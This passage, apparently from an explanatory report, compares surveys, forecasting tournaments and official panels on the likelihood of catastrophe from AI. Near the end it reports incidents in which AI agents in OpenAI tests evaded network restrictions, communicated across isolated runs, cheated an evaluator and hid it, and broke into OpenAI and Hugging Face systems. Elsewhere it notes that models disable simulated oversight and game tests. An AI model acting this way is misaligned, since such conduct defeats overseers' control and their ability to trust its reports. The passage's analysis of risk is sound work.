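Grace gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. The first is that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. This holds whether or not the exact numbers are reliable. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, so they might as well use one from people who know the technology. This is true, but AI researchers are not the only people who can make such guesses, and panels that include trained forecasters have produced different numbers.

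### Why few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) asked about AI risk differently and got a seemingly contradictory result. It surveyed AI researchers in mid-2024, received 4,260 responses from more than 90 countries, and published the full results in March 2026. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for forecasts. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment or control, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Together that is at most 7%, or about 300 people. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers "Our survey suggests not".

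The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about something that is happening already. In the AI Impacts survey, which produced the 5% median, 86% of participants said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. The UCL team's question allowed only one answer, so its results don't count researchers who ranked extinction second.

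Still, the result gives reason to question how firmly researchers believe their 5% estimate. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. Someone who took the estimate literally and ranked concerns by expected deaths would put extinction first, but hardly any researchers did. One possible explanation is that most people don't rank their worries this way. Another is that these researchers rarely think about extinction until someone asks about it, and then produce a number on the spot.

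AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, for leaving out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and for not clearly explaining how the team chose whom to invite. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so it isn't a neutral judge, but 4% is a low response rate. That doesn't show which way the results are biased. Researchers who fear extinction might have been especially keen to answer a question about it, or might have been too few to noticeably affect the results.

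The UCL team also compared researchers with the British public and found that 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Pew Research Center found a larger gap in the United States when it surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in 2024. It reported in April 2025 that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Pew also found that 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

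The pattern resembles the one for GM food, where scientists were also much less worried than the public. But Pew's question about GM food was about safety, while these questions are about the balance of benefits and harms. Someone can think AI will probably do far more good than harm and also believe there is a one in twenty chance of disaster. The experts also have a stake in AI, which gives them reasons to think well of it, and people who expect a technology to make the world worse are less likely to choose a career in it.

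The experts are closer to the public on what to do about the risks. In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In 2023, 70% of the AI Impacts participants wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. They were divided over what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 38% something faster.

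That last result may be out of date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ, since a person could want the leading companies to slow down while hoping for fast progress elsewhere, so it is unclear whether or how much opinion has changed. Both questions are also about policy, so we can't tell from the answers how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

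### Familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers might disagree about extinction because some have never heard the arguments for taking it seriously. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to test this. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in AI safety. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

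Field took this as a reason to teach researchers the basic concepts, which makes sense if learning the arguments makes people more worried. But it could easily be that people who are already worried read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. A survey that questions each person once can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing them would require explaining the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers, then comparing their estimates with those of the other half.

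Unfamiliarity with the subject probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Even if learning explained that whole four-point difference, it would be small beside the interquartile range of 19 points. This evidence is indirect, since thinking a lot about superhuman machines is not quite the same as knowing the safety literature.

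AI Impacts also asked participants about one of the arguments, which comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He warns that a very capable system may do exactly what it is asked and still produce a result that nobody wanted. After reading a summary, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. They had just read the argument, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain this. Many seem to have accepted that the problem is real but concluded that it can wait.

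Other answers suggest where the disagreement might lie. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. Participants rated taking actions to gain power the least likely, and it was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, and the usual argument for extinction depends on it. The median participant was more open to the idea that AI could speed up its own development, and gave roughly even odds that an argument for explosive technological progress is broadly correct. A researcher can therefore expect very powerful AI quite soon and still put the chance of extinction near zero, because they don't expect the AI to seek power.

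Selection alone can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a public event at Harvard University. Before the event began, they answered nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment that AI Impacts had used, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents, but neither that delay nor the slight change to the question is likely to explain a tenfold gap between the two groups' medians.

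People who work on AI safety full time fall in between. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey connected with a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 25% and their mean was 34%. Existential risk usually means extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which is close but not identical to what AI Impacts asked about.

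| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had thought about it little, 2023 | 5% | Not given |
| All AI researchers asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers who had thought about it a lot, 2023 | 9% | Not given |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | 40% to 60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders have probably studied the question more closely than anyone else in the table, but they also chose their careers because they thought the danger was serious, and they work among people who agree. The scientists who worked with recombinant DNA in 1995 were likewise the most knowledgeable group, and one could have guessed from their job that most would favour GM crops. Still, the safety leaders are less isolated than the gap between 5% and 25% suggests, because about a quarter of ordinary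 AI researchers gave answers of roughly 20% or more.

### Estimates by named individuals

News reports quote famous individuals more often than they cite surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build it, collects several such individuals' estimates of the risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. Neither said "extinction", and a civilisation-wide catastrophe could leave billions of people alive.

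Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He calls that figure "ridiculously high", meaning that nobody should accept such a risk. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a warning from Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, in which he gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

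A list of quotations like this is weak evidence of what AI researchers think overall, because reporters seek out people with something alarming to say, and researchers who consider the risk negligible seldom have a reason to announce a percentage. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is one exception. He has put the chance below 0.01% and called it smaller than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has access to the same research, has put it above 99%.

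The motives behind these statements are also hard to judge. An executive who calls AI dangerous might be advertising how powerful the product is, or saying something true that could cost the company money. Departing employees have less to protect. One safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

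The time limit makes that a much stronger claim than Nanda's, although the percentages are similar. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while the AI Impacts median of 5% within 100 years is about 0.05% a year. The AI Impacts figure is twenty times lower even though it also covers disempowerment.

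## Expert panels forecasting catastrophe from AI

Researchers spent about fifteen minutes on the AI Impacts survey, received no reward for accuracy and did not see anyone else's reasoning. If haste explains much of their disagreement about extinction, people should disagree less when they have weeks to think, a reward for accurate forecasts and opponents to argue with. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, began testing this in 2022.

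### A tournament on threats to humanity

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning, with prizes for good arguments.

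Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because most of the forecasters will die before anyone can check them. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts. But the method cannot reward anyone for being right when everyone else is wrong.

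The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

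The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2050 it is 37 times as high, and for 2030 it is 200 times as high, so the two groups must disagree partly about when the danger will arrive. The experts' 3%, which came after months of work and under a scoring rule, is not far from the 5% that AI Impacts got with a quick questionnaire, though that question also included disempowerment.

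In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. This may be a reason to trust the lower numbers, but the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect membership in that community.

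The teams' written arguments focused on whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and argued that a machine would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Worried participants replied that there are many possible methods, such as engineered diseases, and that an AI system would need to succeed only once. They added that it might also try to stop people from switching it off.

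Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

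Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants had not considered AI closely enough, since they had dozens of questions to answer and many were new to the arguments about it. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people that dealt only with AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

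The panelists forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% after 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20% after 31 hours. Persuasion did not account for all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the small change in the gap is more informative than its size, which is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

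Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out at least one important claim, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. A reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that the concerned group's own summary began with this claim.

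Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't move the sceptics, but they would take a demonstration of such abilities seriously.

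The larger differences were about the long run. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for a machine to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

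Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. Another commenter considered this a mistake because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The objection has some merit. If an argument for extinction depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, there is only a 33% chance that all five are true. But the same arithmetic weakens the sceptics' case if survival requires five things to go right. The two sides disagree partly about which outcome depends on more steps, and there is no precedent to settle it because nobody has built this kind of AI before.

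For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether people on their own side changed their minds. Relying on them is sensible if they notice evidence others miss, but it also means that eleven matching estimates are much weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

### What a larger panel expects

The institute's largest continuing project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

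In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined, as in the tournament, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

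| Median expert's probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Participants explained the difference mainly by saying that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this large to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario.

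The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without either scenario as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2% lies between the 5% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament and the superforecasters' 0.73%. Because the two groups of experts are different people, the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried, but it suggests that the choice of experts can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

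The institute's summary gives no interquartile range for the catastrophe question, so other surveys are the best guide to how much the answers vary. The middle half of answers about extinction or disempowerment spanned 19 percentage points in the AI Impacts survey and 36 points, from 14% to 50%, among the 59 AI safety leaders.

The panel's answers were quite different when the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction but slightly more worried about an event of this size. Participants most often expected such an event to involve cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

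### The Delphi study and its comparison with nuclear power

A separate group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked about disasters between these two sizes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

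For each of 24 kinds of risk from AI, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Participants gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% when participants assumed sensible and affordable precautions.

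The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in the other panels. A million deaths were enough, compared with about 800 million in the tournament and in LEAP. An event could also qualify without any deaths if it caused $100 billion in losses or a harm that has no price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

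The format probably raised the estimates too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study. The panel gave every risk on the list more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. The list includes categories from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* such as exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. It is hard to see how those could have a one-in-twenty chance of killing a million people or costing $100 billion by 2030, although the threshold for social harms is vague enough that they might still count as catastrophic.

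Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants' nominations, and 163 of these (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The team acknowledges that its participants may be more worried than other experts and that they have no track record as forecasters.

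LEAP's forecasts provide a rough check on the Delphi panel's. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths. Some of the discrepancy arises because the Delphi study used means instead of medians and included social harms. The rest is presumably a real difference between the two panels.

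After three rounds of discussion, most put the expected harm near the middle of the scale, but the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed less about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, than about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that in nuclear power or aviation "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable". Regulators would certainly refuse to license a single reactor with a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years, but the study's figures cover AI worldwide, so the fair comparison is with all the world's reactors together. Fukushima, which cost an estimated $166 billion, would count as a catastrophe by the study's definition. One such accident between 1965 and 2021 implies about an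 8% chance in any five years, or 16% if Chernobyl also cost more than $100 billion.

So nuclear power has arguably run risks of this size, and people did not simply accept them. Germany closed its reactors, and engineers redesigned others. Thompson's comparison is stronger for deaths than for money, because no nuclear accident has come close to killing a million people. But the study combines the two, so its figures do not show how many experts were thinking of deaths. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give a valid total either, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

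### How the threshold affects agreement

The three projects by the Forecasting Research Institute can be ordered by the severity of the outcome being forecast. The table compares the median forecasts of superforecasters or sceptics with those of experts or concerned participants. The forecasts are for 2100, except those for the least severe outcome, which are for 2050.

| Outcome | Superforecasters or sceptics | Experts or concerned group | Higher figure divided by lower |
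|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP) | 70% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years (tournament) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left (tournament) | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Over 60% of humanity dead within five years (collaboration) | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Extinction or million-year collapse (collaboration) | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

The rows in the last column are not directly comparable, because the collaboration deliberately recruited opponents. But participants in both the tournament and the collaboration gave forecasts for two outcomes, and in each study the gap was wider for the worse outcome. The close agreement in the first row is partly arithmetic, since two groups that both consider something likely cannot give probabilities that differ by a factor of eight. Converting the probabilities to odds removes this limit, and the ratio is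 still only about 1.4.

People can largely agree on how likely small disasters are because they can extrapolate from things that already happen, such as cyberattacks and software failures. Each larger outcome adds a step that nobody has observed. In the collaboration, the sceptics thought extinction or permanent collapse was about an eighth as likely as the death of 60% of humanity, while the concerned group thought it was more than half as likely. The sceptics seem to have expected any survivors to rebuild, and the concerned group seems to have expected an AI that could kill most people to kill the rest.

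Experts do agree about smaller disasters, but the threshold for these is fairly low. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and that doesn't mean aviation threatens civilisation.

### What forecasting records show

Arguments did not settle the disagreement, but some of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

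| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four tests are not independent, because all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models. Treated as a single test, using average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios as if the tests were independent would give about 65 to 1.

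Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which would explain why the experts did better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

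Newer evidence points the same way on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most LEAP participants expected. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result had not been formally validated by late October.

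Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so he had some stake in finding that cautious forecasters were wrong. But he openly acknowledges his own forecasting errors and grants that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on jobs or economic growth so far.

Superforecasters' views on AI have moved closer to experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given in mid-2025 with those given nine months later, on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work by 2047, three years earlier than the median expert did.

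If forecasters were right about AI progress, that is some evidence that they are right about extinction too, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is moving quickly should therefore raise their estimate several-fold, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

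Forecasts of test scores address only one part of the disagreement. Someone can predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether an AI system would try to harm people, or whether governments would stop it in time. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold. Similarly, in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

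Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. If it does not survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Forecasts of smaller disasters are much easier to check, many of them within a decade. But experts and superforecasters give nearly the same probabilities for those, so the results will not show which group to believe about extinction.

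## Official reports and joint statements on AI risk

Committees have reviewed the evidence on GM food and nuclear power, so readers can consult their reports instead of weighing surveys against forecasts. Governments have tried to create something similar for AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is the closest counterpart to the National Academies' report on GM crops. Its second edition came out in February 2026.

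### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed. A team of over 30 wrote the text under Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of AI turning out catastrophic at 20%. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers to comment on drafts, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not nominate an adviser.

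Several prominent sceptics worked on the report, which matters because Bengio's own views might make other sceptics suspicious of it. Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, probably the best-known case against expecting a superintelligence to escape human control. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its slant, was also a senior adviser. Because people who disagree this much reviewed the report, its statements are better evidence than the same statements from one camp would be.

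The AI report is still limited evidence of expert agreement, because contributors did not have to endorse the text. Reviewers sent comments, and the writers decided which to adopt. A disclaimer states that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on the report, including Bengio. When an EU expert group reviewed the nuclear assessment, Claudia Engelhardt could record her objections alongside the 28 opposing votes, whereas advisers who dissent from the AI report appear in it only as "some experts".

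### What it concludes about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They write that some experts believe this could lead to human extinction. They also report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it would be. This second group could include people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50%. Bengio and colleagues used the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI capabilities, but they give no probability for loss of control and do not say how many experts hold each view.

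They argue that three conditions would have to hold at the same time. For each condition, the table shows what they treat as established as of late 2025 and what they leave open.

| Condition | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI is able to undermine human control | Models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories and can often tell when someone is testing them. Agents still failed at long tasks. | Which combination of abilities would be enough, and when AI might have it |
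| AI tends to use those abilities harmfully | Systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and training can reward unwanted shortcuts. | Whether today's failures foreshadow worse ones, and whether current remedies will work on more capable systems |
| People deploy it where it can do harm | Competition gives companies reasons to deploy early and spend less on safeguards. | How much access and authority people will give to AI |

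Most of the left-hand entries describe things that researchers have observed, and most of the right-hand ones are predictions.

The first edition, published in January 2025, also reported that opinion on how likely loss of control is "varies greatly". It sorted experts into those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it modestly likely but serious enough to matter. The 2026 edition merges the last two groups. So the main disagreement did not shrink between editions, although the evidence about the first condition grew. Models became better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, and the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

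The National Academies compared GM crops with their alternatives, and the Joint Research Centre did the same for nuclear power. Neither found evidence of greater harm. Bengio and colleagues give no such verdict on future AI and instead describe a range of views. They do conclude that the AI systems that existed when they wrote could not cause a loss of control. Like the verdict on GM food, this conclusion covers only existing products, but it may become outdated sooner, because AI companies replace their best models within months, while a GM soybean can stay on the market for decades.

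### The UN panel and the Hugging Face break-in

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Countries approved its 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

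The General Assembly asked the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) recorded less disagreement about loss of control than Bengio's other team had five months earlier. It warns that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more autonomy, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It gives no probability, and the report's main passages on the subject do not mention that some experts consider severe loss of control implausible. The panel's examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions include jobs, productivity and AI-assisted biological attacks, but not loss of control. The omission may mean little because these were only examples, but someone who read nothing else could think that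 experts largely agreed.

The panel's 40 members affirmed that they broadly agreed with the findings, but they did not have to accept every point. The General Assembly had excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope.

The panel is also not a fully independent second opinion. Besides Bengio, two of its members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. The seven organisations that reviewed GM food had also read much the same studies as one another, but they at least reached a verdict that others could check against those studies.

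Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Science can't guarantee that a new GM crop is harmless either. Bengio's statement is true, but it gives little information about the size of the risk, because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two.

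In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief describing incidents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. AI agents got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no person directed the individual steps.

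Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment, the same three conditions as in the table, had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Agents that evaded restrictions over several weeks arguably meet that definition already, but they do not meet the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report, because people stopped them. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

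The incident weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner and that its staff had not responded to signs that the models had left their test environment. The argument still has some force, because the damage was far below any threshold for catastrophe that the expert panels had used. A sceptic can reasonably say that companies learn from small failures like this, but the incident also fits a worried researcher's reply that more capable agents might hide better.

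### National academies and research priorities

No national academy appears to have judged the overall risk of catastrophe from AI. The US National Academies examined one possible route to catastrophe in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee concluded that existing AI tools could help design simple biological agents such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers used AI to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses don't infect people, and the researchers started from a known virus, so the committee's conclusion was not exactly wrong. But it became outdated much faster than the National Academies' findings on GM maize.

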